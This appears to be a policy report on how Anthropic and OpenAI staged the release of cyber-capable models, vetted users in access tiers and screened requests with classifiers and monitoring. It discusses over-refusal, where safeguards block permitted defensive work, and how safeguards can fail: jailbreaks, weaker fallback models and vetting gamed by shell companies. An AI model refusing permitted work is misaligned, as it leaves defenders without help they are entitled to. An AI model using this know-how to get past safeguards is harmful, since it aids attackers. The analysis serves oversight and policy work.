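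OpenAI was more careful with GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November and also rates as Critical. OpenAI first gave the model to "select" customers of Daybreak Red, with wider access to follow over time, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco were among the first users. Even approval for the more permissive tier did not guarantee access.

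Twelve days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and API developers all at once, together with a cheaper model called GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Defenders do not seem to have been given earlier access, although OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its most capable model yet for cyber security and rates both models as Critical.

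OpenAI instead restricted risky cyber requests more tightly by default, because its new models were better at exploiting software flaws. It had tested them on flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine that became public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Sol's price per token is a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions hamper some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

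One argument for skipping the early stage is that once the public has a safeguarded version of one Critical model, a short delay before the next does little for defenders, and approved organisations can still use less restricted models. But bypassed safeguards become more dangerous with each release, because someone who gets past those of GPT-6.2 Astra gains a noticeably better tool for attacks than before. A staged release would at least have let OpenAI test the new safeguards on a small group first, which was one purpose of its June preview of GPT-5.6 Sol.

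| Date (2026) | Model | First recipients | Stated ground | Next widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 Glasswing partners | Time to fix flaws before similar models spread | About 150 more organisations on 2 June |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable: all customers. Mythos: a small group of vetted organisations | Fable blocks dual-use cyber work | Mythos 5 scans for Enterprise customers on 21 August |
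| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | A small group of trusted partners | Request from the US government | General release planned for the following weeks |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders in Daybreak Red | Equip defenders before attackers use AI at scale | Open to applications from individuals and organisations |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of Daybreak organisations | Time for businesses to address vulnerabilities | Paid ChatGPT plans and API planned within days |
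| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Security research within an authorised scope | Gradual, with no date |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users; API developers | Tighter safeguards on risky cyber requests | None needed for the safeguarded version |

### The US government asks to go first

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on the same day Anthropic announced its 150 new partners. He had put off an earlier version in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

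*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes an order that requires federal agencies to develop a classified set of tests for cyber skills and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies must also design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can find out whether their models qualify. The developer of a qualifying model can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with it to choose the trusted partners who get the model early. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or permit.

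News reports and lawyers differ on when the 30-day government review takes place. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) puts it before a model's broader release. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* puts it before release to other trusted partners, as Taft does. On the lawyers' reading, the government gets the model before defenders as well as before the public. Under that reading, if attackers will have an equal tool in six months regardless, a full 30-day review uses about a sixth of the time defenders have left.

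The review could be worth that, because government agencies may know of threats that a developer does not, and an outside test is a check on a company that wants to sell its model. But the tests are classified, so neither the public nor a foreign government can see where the threshold is. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to prepare for the tests and to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, which suggests that the law firm expected some of them to take part.

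The government was already influencing who got a model before the arrangement was ready. The order gave agencies 60 days, until the start of August, to prepare it. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated below Critical, to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were.

OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the quickest path to a general release. The request was legally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the directive that had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI was almost certainly aware of that directive.

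### Did the developers choose winners?

The main objection to staged release is that a private company decides who gets protection first. Anthropic's partners in April included JPMorganChase, while a foreign bank outside the programme had to defend itself against the same future attackers with weaker tools and had no say in the selection. A financial regulator without access could not test the risk the model posed to the banks it supervised, and had to rely on what Anthropic and the banks told it. A small security firm had to compete with large ones that could already build the model into their services.

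Giving some companies early access can also protect those without it. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in an operating system, every customer who installs the update benefits, including a foreign bank without early access. This is the best argument for starting with companies whose software is widely used. It does not apply to a payment system the bank wrote itself or a server its staff misconfigured, because another company's patch will not fix those.

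A small first group also limited the risk of leaks while the safeguards were untested. This justifies a delay of weeks better than one of many months. Chris Boehm's complaint that 200 organisations make little difference was fair when he made it in June, and Anthropic's estimate of how many needed access supports him.

Later expansions addressed part of the objection. The June group covered more countries and included sectors such as water and healthcare. Since August, foreign banks with a Claude Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos scan their own code, which addresses much of the problem with in-house payment systems. This helps regulators less, because they have little code of their own to scan and need to learn how well the model can attack systems. Anthropic said in June that it would prioritize safety testers in future expansions, but it did not mention financial regulators.

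Smaller defenders have more ways to get access to OpenAI's models. Individuals can apply to Daybreak, and OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part. OpenAI also lets security companies use its controlled-access models on behalf of clients, so clients don't have to build and run their own cyber AI programmes. A utility with one overworked administrator would probably benefit more from this than from direct access to the models.

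Admitted users do not all get the same access. In one OpenAI test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra under Daybreak Blue refused all of them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says some researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, while defenders who follow the rules cannot get the same requests answered.

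Defenders sometimes stay out by their own choice rather than the developer's. Semafor reported on 3 September that the Pentagon, one of the largest organisations with networks to defend, had affirmed its ban on Mythos.

Both companies have also subsidised defensive work. Anthropic first donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added the Defender Advantage Fund, which provides $35 million in Claude credits. The fund supports patching flaws in widely used open-source projects, automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. OpenAI announced a $1 billion initiative for security professionals in Daybreak who protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It also says it is devoting significant computing power, free of charge, to finding and fixing flaws in open-source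 software.

OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, on a search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. At that price, Anthropic's $35 million would pay for about 29 such searches, and $1 billion for more than 800. By this rough measure, $35 million is enough to help a few dozen major projects but not hundreds of thousands of organisations. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it is starting with a small number of large grants.

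Credits also pay for finding flaws, which is no longer the hardest part of the work. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A model can draft a patch, but a volunteer maintainer still has to read it and decide whether it breaks something else, and credits do not pay for the maintainer's time. The $4 million in donations could, at least in principle, but it is about a ninth the size of the credit fund.

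The subsidies still leave developers to choose who gets access. Anthropic selects who receives its grants, much as it selected its Glasswing partners. An organisation that builds its scanning around free Claude credits will also have a reason to stay with Claude when the credits run out.

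## Identity checks and access tiers

For the first six months, Anthropic picked the organisations that could prompt Mythos. On 6 October 2026 it began taking applications. It merged Project Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, an older scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted customers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's public models "block most cyber work" to hinder attackers, and that defenders still need the strongest tools. OpenAI has taken applications for a similar scheme since February.

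A request for an exploit looks the same whoever sends it, so both developers check who applicants are and what work they do. They then relax the safeguards as far as that work seems to require.

### An application, step by step

Suppose Claude keeps blocking a hospital group's security analyst from studying malware found on an infected computer. She probably can't apply for access herself, because Anthropic accepts only one application per organisation, and it must come from an owner or administrator of the organisation's paid account.

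The owner signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and applies as a business. He gives the group's legal name, address and registration number, and has a passport or other government photo ID ready. Anthropic may ask him to take a live selfie, which makes it harder to apply with someone else's passport. He then describes what the security team does and how it will use Claude.

Next, he formally states that the group has the required security controls. For the lowest tier, staff must log in with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and the group must replace its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the models, and anyone who copies the key can use them too.

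Anthropic itself enforces the rule on keys for customers of Claude Console, its developer service. A Console workspace stays inactive if its keys last longer than seven days. For other controls, such as the background checks that higher tiers require, the organisation only has to state in its application that it has them in place.

From 15 December 2026, staff at organisations in the lowest tier will need phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware security key. An attacker can trick an employee into typing an ordinary login code into a fake website and use it at once on the real one, but a hardware key responds only to the real site's address. Anthropic will also stop accepting long-lived API keys at this tier. It recommends that programs instead prove their identity through the organisation's own infrastructure and receive short-lived credentials.

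Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days. If it turns the hospital group down, the group can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days. If it approves the group, an administrator must still switch on access for chosen staff before the analyst notices any difference. The administrator can add more people later without a new application, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the access.

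### Anthropic's three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming; writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
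| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced weekly; stricter rules from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network connections, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
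| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

Customers in higher tiers face fewer blocks on the same models. Some bans apply to everyone: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last ban will catch only careless attackers, because nobody has to state an intent. Under Red Team Access, Anthropic also keeps real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

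Red Team applicants must show that attacking systems is their job. A company's own red team names its leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The company also proves that it has a security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from an outside auditor or a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least 12 months. The team shows its skill through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

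A penetration-testing firm needs one of the following in its own name: accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams), or recent credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue. A small firm with none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work for a client. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

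Specialized Access, the top tier, is for teams with permission to attack systems such as flight software, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Applicants must list the work that Red Team Access still blocks. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid, and Anthropic advises most infrastructure operators to apply for Defense Access instead. Anthropic and the US government review every Specialized Access application together, so a European grid operator that wants to use this tier to test its own equipment must pass a review that includes American officials.

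Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. If each of the roughly 200 members filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access.

An honest and competent applicant can still be refused access. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Better evidence won't help some security firms, because they can't change the laws of the country they work in.

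### How much each tier unlocks

Anthropic tested the difference between tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation with many stages. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each challenge under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security reported these results:

| Safeguards | Runs blocked at some point | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
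| No programme access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

For complete attacks, Defense Access is much closer to public access than to Red Team Access. Anthropic intends this, since incident responders rarely need to carry out a complete attack. The similarity also explains why Anthropic is willing to check Defense applicants in two days and let each organisation approve any number of users.

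The four completed runs show that Defense Access occasionally fails to block an attack. A Defense user who kept trying might eventually complete one, although repeated attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to notice. The test did not measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work, because it included only the kind of operation the tier is supposed to stop.

### OpenAI's path from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

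OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme with an automated identity check for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies applied through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI said it would use objective criteria so that legitimate defenders of any size could qualify.

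Later that month OpenAI opened the programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said the company should not be the sole judge of who gets its tools (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). But OpenAI still had to approve each applicant, and it differed from Anthropic mainly in how many it was willing to approve.

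In May the programme had three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates these levels with a published flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and may offer help with a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With relaxed safeguards, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

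The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the site and tests it on a local copy of the vulnerable software. The user gives the website's address but no evidence of permission to attack it, so OpenAI relies on the checks it made when it approved the user and on later monitoring.

In August OpenAI replaced the two upper levels with Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate checks on requests to general models, and Daybreak Red, with its specially trained ones. OpenAI compared them on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits:

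| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the separate checks made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol's training already leads it to refuse nearly all such requests. A customer needs a different model for this work, and only Red provides one. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure whether a model attempts a request, not whether its answer works. They also provide little information about how useful Blue is for malware analysis or code review, the tasks OpenAI designed it for.

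Anthropic's Red Team tier, by contrast, removed every block in the CyScenarioBench test without changing the model. OpenAI's customers get a specialised model, which can be worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Customers may also have to wait for the specialised version of a new model. GPT-6 Cyber, based on GPT-6 Astra, arrived nine weeks after Astra.

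OpenAI tightened its login rules as it made its models more permissive. From 1 June, individuals who used its most permissive models had to switch on Advanced Account Security, a stronger form of login protection. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for every individual account in Daybreak.

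When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it added a rule about where requests can come from. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reported that, by default, a program can use the model only from networks OpenAI has approved for that customer. A thief who copied a customer's key would then also need a way into the customer's network. Anthropic's upper tiers instead limit what the customer's own systems can connect to. That seems more useful for containing a model or an employee that tries to reach a system outside the test.

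The November changes also gave defenders of critical infrastructure their own Daybreak Red group. Riley said that OpenAI was opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer and offering early Astra access under Blue to more organisations and individual researchers.

In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a separate programme for infrastructure operators, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It provides models, threat research and on-site engineers to people who protect the control systems of power grids, water supplies and transport networks. An on-site engineer may help a small water company more than a higher access tier would.

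| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Tier for defensive work | Defense Access | Blue |
| Tier for offensive testing | Red Team Access | Red |
| Narrowest access | Specialized Access, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, at first for selected Red customers |
| What changes on approval | Blocks on the same models | Blue removes separate checks; Red provides specially trained models |
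| Individuals | Defense Access only | Can apply for Blue and Red |
| Login | Phishing-resistant in the upper tiers, and in every tier from 15 December | Hardware keys for individual accounts |
| Network rule | Limits on outgoing connections in the upper tiers | Approved networks only, by default, for programs that use GPT-6 Cyber |
| Critical infrastructure | Mostly Defense Access, plus a separate support programme | Its own group within Red |
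| Through Amazon Bedrock | Only customers exempt from data retention, for now | Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) |

The most important difference for a freelance penetration tester is that OpenAI will consider individuals for its offensive tier, while Anthropic will not, however strong their record. A freelancer who runs a registered company with a second certified tester could still apply to Anthropic as a small firm.

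### Access through a product

Approval for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval to offer a service to clients. The firm must explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off the application. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. A firm that serves clients without this approval can lose its place in the programme.

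In a managed service, a testing firm's staff prompt the model and review the results before a client sees them. If ten testing firms each had 75 approved users and 400 clients, 750 people could prompt the model, and their work would protect 4,000 organisations. If each client instead had a five-person team with direct access, 20,000 people could prompt it, and Anthropic would have to check 4,000 organisations instead of ten.

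A constrained product can serve even more organisations, because the firm's staff don't have to handle every result. Anthropic limits these products to the work that Defense Access permits. An attack tool that any client could use against a target would be much harder to justify, even if the client never saw the model's raw output.

Claude Security is Anthropic's own version of this idea. Its Mythos 5.2 scans require no programme membership, but they give users no other access to Mythos. When Anthropic introduced the scans, it explained that developers working on fixes in Claude Code, its programming tool, use its usual models. Thousands of developers at a company can therefore benefit from Mythos even if nobody there can prompt it.

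Open-source projects have a similar route through OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October. It gives projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models, so a volunteer maintainer can get findings without paying for a plan or passing a review for relaxed safeguards.

Some coding tools run on Claude and let approved users prompt it themselves with Defense or Red Team Access. These users have the same freedom as direct customers, so the developer has to check them in the same way.

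Managed services also require many clients to trust the same testers. A dishonest tester at a hospital group could misuse what the model finds in that group's systems, while one at a firm with 400 clients may see unfixed flaws in many companies. Penetration-testing firms have always carried this risk, but it grows when a model finds more flaws that each tester could steal.

### Which tier a bank should use

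A bank might have a 20-person red team and 3,000 developers. The red team attacks the bank's own website and internal network with permission, so it should apply for Red Team Access. The bank would name the team's leader, show a security certificate or its annual report, and confirm that someone approves every test in advance. As a critical infrastructure operator, it may also need to show that it is listed in a register for its sector. While the team waits for a decision, it can use Defense Access if the bank qualifies.

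The bank's 20 testers fit within the limit of 75, but in Claude Console every administrator of the bank's account also counts toward the limit, even one who never tests anything. That leaves room for 55 administrators who aren't testers. If the bank appointed a 56th, every workspace would lose its relaxed safeguards, possibly in the middle of a test, until the bank was back within the limit.

Most of the 3,000 developers need no special access. They can use public models to review the bank's code, look for flaws and patch known problems, and Claude Security can scan the same code with Mythos. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for developers who do security work. If 150 of the 3,000 regularly confirm vulnerabilities or investigate attacks, the bank should give Defense Access to those 150.

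The bank probably doesn't need Specialized Access. It sends payments through interbank networks, but other organisations usually run those networks, and the bank cannot authorise attacks on them. If it had permission to test one, it should apply only for the few testers whose work Red Team Access still blocked. Any outside testing firm it hires needs its own approval.

With OpenAI's models, the red team would apply for Daybreak Red and the 150 developers for Blue. The other 2,850 would use the public models.

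### What the checks can show

The identity checks give good evidence that a company exists and that a real person has applied on its behalf. They make it harder to open many accounts under false names, and if someone misuses the model, the developer knows whom to contact or report. Certificates and past work show that a team can probably do the job it describes.

Evidence of skill is less useful for judging honesty, since a criminal can be a skilled tester. Some of this evidence may also be getting easier to obtain. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with one recent CVE credit, and cyber-capable models have made new flaws much cheaper to find. A new firm could scan open-source code with a public model, report a real flaw and use the credit in its application. Anthropic might still reject the application, but a CVE credit is weaker evidence of skill than it was two years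 ago.

A group willing to wait could also register a company, do honest work for a year and then apply for access. No identity check can rule this out, because the company would be what it claimed to be when it applied. The cost and delay will deter most criminals, but a state intelligence service could fund the company and wait.

Developers rely on the customer's word that the owner of each target has agreed to the test, which is the fact that matters most. A bank can confirm that its procedure is to authorise tests in advance, but the developer still cannot tell whether a particular target belongs to the bank.

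Employees are another gap. Anthropic checks the organisation and the person who applies, while the employer runs the background checks on its own testers. Those checks can find a past conviction but not a future grudge. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would misuse the model. The chance that at least one such person has relaxed safeguards depends heavily on how many people the bank approves:

| People with relaxed safeguards | Chance that at least one would misuse them |
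|---|---|
| 20 (red team only) | 2% |
| 170 (red team and 150 developers) | 16% |
| 3,020 (everyone) | 95% |

The rate is invented, but the pattern explains why Anthropic limits the number of users in its two upper tiers. It also suggests that a bank should not give all its developers Defense Access just because that tier has no default limit.

### What wrong refusals cost

Stricter checks keep out more attackers but also more defenders. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious. If the checks catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the honest ones, 10 attackers get in and the developer turns away 495 defenders. Whether this is acceptable depends on the tier. Ten attackers with Defense Access, which blocked 46 of 50 attacks in Anthropic's test, would do less harm than ten with Red Team Access, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence from applicants for Defense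 Access, the lower tier, as Anthropic does.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. Suppose a patch isn't ready and an administrator asks for an exploit to test a temporary workaround. If the model gives her a version checker instead, she can learn whether the old software is still installed, but not whether the workaround stops the attack.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's August announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed at, on and off, for weeks. He credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, and as a customer quoted in a product launch, he is not a neutral source. Still, refusals that delay a team by even a few days may do the most harm during an attack.

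Delays in approval have a similar effect. A hospital that needs Red Team Access to check its defences against a newly published exploit may wait more than two weeks for a decision, while criminals can use the exploit immediately. The hospital can hire a firm that already has approval, if it can afford one. Otherwise its testers may turn to an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and then neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see what they do.

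## Blocking and monitoring misuse

A developer that checks its customers' identities still doesn't know what they will ask a model to do or whose systems they will attack. These checks also cover only a small minority of users, because anyone can buy the public versions of these models. Developers therefore screen requests as they arrive and keep records so they can look for misuse that the screening missed.

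### The same request from two customers

Suppose a penetration tester asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit for a known web server flaw. Anthropic's classifiers check her prompt before the model receives it, and they should flag it because Anthropic built them to block exploit writing, among other tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the earlier Fable 5, reports that flagged prompts never reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

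Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so the tester may still not get her exploit. If she does, a weaker model will have written it. In its system card (published safety report) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers detect cyber work well enough that Fable 5 performs about as well on it as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. The block therefore removes the stronger model's advantage but still leaves some help with hacking available.

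Users do not always notice the switch. Help Net Security reported at the launch of Fable 5 that Anthropic informs users of it, while *Claude Fable 5 d'Anthropic exaspère les experts de la cyber* (2026), a post on the French-language security blog dcod.ch, described the change as silent. Both could be right about different products. Claude Code recorded the switch as a separate event in its log, so a program that read only the answers could miss it. The software blogger paddo recalled in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July after its suspension. An outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

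The fallback may also be a weak point. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An older model is less capable but may be easier to manipulate.

If the tester has Red Team Access, she can send the same prompt to Mythos 5.2, which should answer it directly. If she has only Defense Access, the prompt might still be blocked.

Approved customers face fewer blocks but no less monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps their data too, and people review the sessions that automated checks flag. Blocking can stop an attack before it starts but also stops legitimate work, while keeping records interrupts no one but helps only if someone reads them in time.

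### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

Attackers are rare among the users of a popular model, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million sessions, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
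|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Share of flagged sessions that are malicious = 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

Improving the detection rate would barely increase the share of flagged sessions that are malicious. Even if the classifier caught all 100 malicious sessions, that share would rise only to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 8.7%.

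Anthropic's figures suggest that its safeguards mostly flag harmless sessions. When it launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, across all the subjects they cover. If the true rate was close to 5% and 1 session in 10,000 was malicious, at most 0.2% of the flagged sessions were malicious.

This is a good reason to give flagged users a weaker model instead of banning them. In the example, banning on a single flag would affect about 105 harmless sessions for every malicious one. A wrongly flagged customer who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses some quality but can keep working.

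More evidence can strengthen a weak suspicion. If a second check had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the sessions that both checks flagged would be malicious. Fable's safeguards look for patterns across several requests, which can supply some of this evidence. But two checks on the same customer are rarely independent. An honest tester who asks for an exploit, then for a way to steal passwords from a test network, looks suspicious both times for the same reason.

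Identity checks help reduce false alarms because security professionals probably cause a large share of them. If 6,000 of the 9,999 wrongly flagged sessions came from professionals, and those professionals all moved to a trusted-access programme, the classifier would flag 3,999 harmless sessions and 95 malicious ones among the remaining public users. The malicious share of flagged sessions would rise from 0.9% to 2.3%.

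Attackers should be even rarer inside the programme than among the public, so a flag there is more likely to be a false alarm, which favours human review over automatic blocking. However, an attacker who takes over an approved account is harder to spot, because requests for exploits are normal for that account.

False alarms increase in proportion to the number of sessions. At 100 million sessions a day, the classifier in the example would flag about a million and miss 500 malicious ones. If each flagged session took five minutes to review, the developer would need about 10,500 reviewers working eight-hour days. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people. At that scale, reviewers can read only a small selection of sessions, and software has to choose which ones.

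An approved group is small enough for human reviewers to monitor. If 5,000 approved users each ran 10 sessions a day and a classifier adjusted to their work flagged 1% of them, five or six reviewers could read the 500 flagged sessions each day. Each expansion of a trusted-access programme makes monitoring harder, and may admit a larger share of attackers if the checks become less strict.

### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

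Security professionals complained about false alarms as soon as Fable 5 came out. dcod.ch, drawing partly on TechCrunch, reported that the safeguards blocked harmless work such as writing an encryption function, and that the address of a technology news post was enough to trigger them.

Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks, Anthropic deliberately chose what it called a wider safety margin and said the classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses. It reported fewer wrong blocks than in Fable 5 at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to activate than those on Opus 5. The remaining blocks also reduce performance on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 scored five points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and paddo describes the tasks involved as having no cyber content.

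Anthropic reduced the blocks much further with Fable 5.2. In early testing across its chat service, Claude Code and Cowork, it counted about 60% fewer cyber blocks, about 40% fewer biology blocks and about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

The article gives no measurement to support the claim of equal robustness. It mentions that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but only when discussing the model's unsafe behaviour, not attempts to bypass the classifiers. Anthropic's product page also calls the safeguards robust without giving a figure, and refers readers to the system card for detailed safety results.

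The two claims are compatible. In the illustrative million sessions, a 60% cut would leave about 4,040 flagged sessions. The classifier could catch the same 95 malicious sessions if it wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones instead of 1%. But it could also catch only 50 and flag almost the same total. Malicious sessions are such a small part of the total that a count of blocks gives almost no information about how many attacks get through.

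Anthropic could settle whether the two versions of its safeguards are equally robust by running both on the same harmful requests and jailbreak attempts and publishing how many each missed. The reduction in blocks is a measured benefit for customers, but until Anthropic publishes that comparison, the only support for equal robustness is its own claim.

Even if the classifiers are as robust as before, the risk could still rise because the model behind them has improved. Anthropic still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, as it did in June. On CyScenarioBench, its test of multi-stage operations, Anthropic reports 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. If the same number of malicious requests reach Fable as before, the people who send them now get more capable help.

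### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A classifier can miss a request by chance, but attackers also look for ways to make it fail. A *narrow* jailbreak works only for particular forbidden requests, such as those seeking one kind of answer about one kind of software. A *universal* jailbreak works across a broad range of requests, so an attacker with one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

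The difference matters because a serious intrusion takes many steps. A full attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32. Suppose an attacker had several narrow jailbreaks and a 90% chance of getting help with each step. If each step's outcome were independent of the others, the attacker would get help with all 32 only about 3% of the time. In practice, attackers can retry or do some steps themselves, but every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to detect the attacker.

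In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* set out a strategy of *defence in depth*, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Anthropic tries to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to develop, and monitors use of the model to quickly find successful attacks and stop them. It doubts that any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and expects that someone will eventually find universal ones.

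Monitoring makes expensive jailbreaks less worthwhile. If a group spent $100,000 on developing one and could use it for 100 days, each day of use would cost $1,000. If Anthropic found and blocked it after five days, each day would cost $20,000. A state might accept that price for an important target, but an ordinary criminal group probably would not.

Anthropic described the reported jailbreak that led to the government order as narrow. It said the demonstration it reviewed had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders have only Anthropic's assessment.

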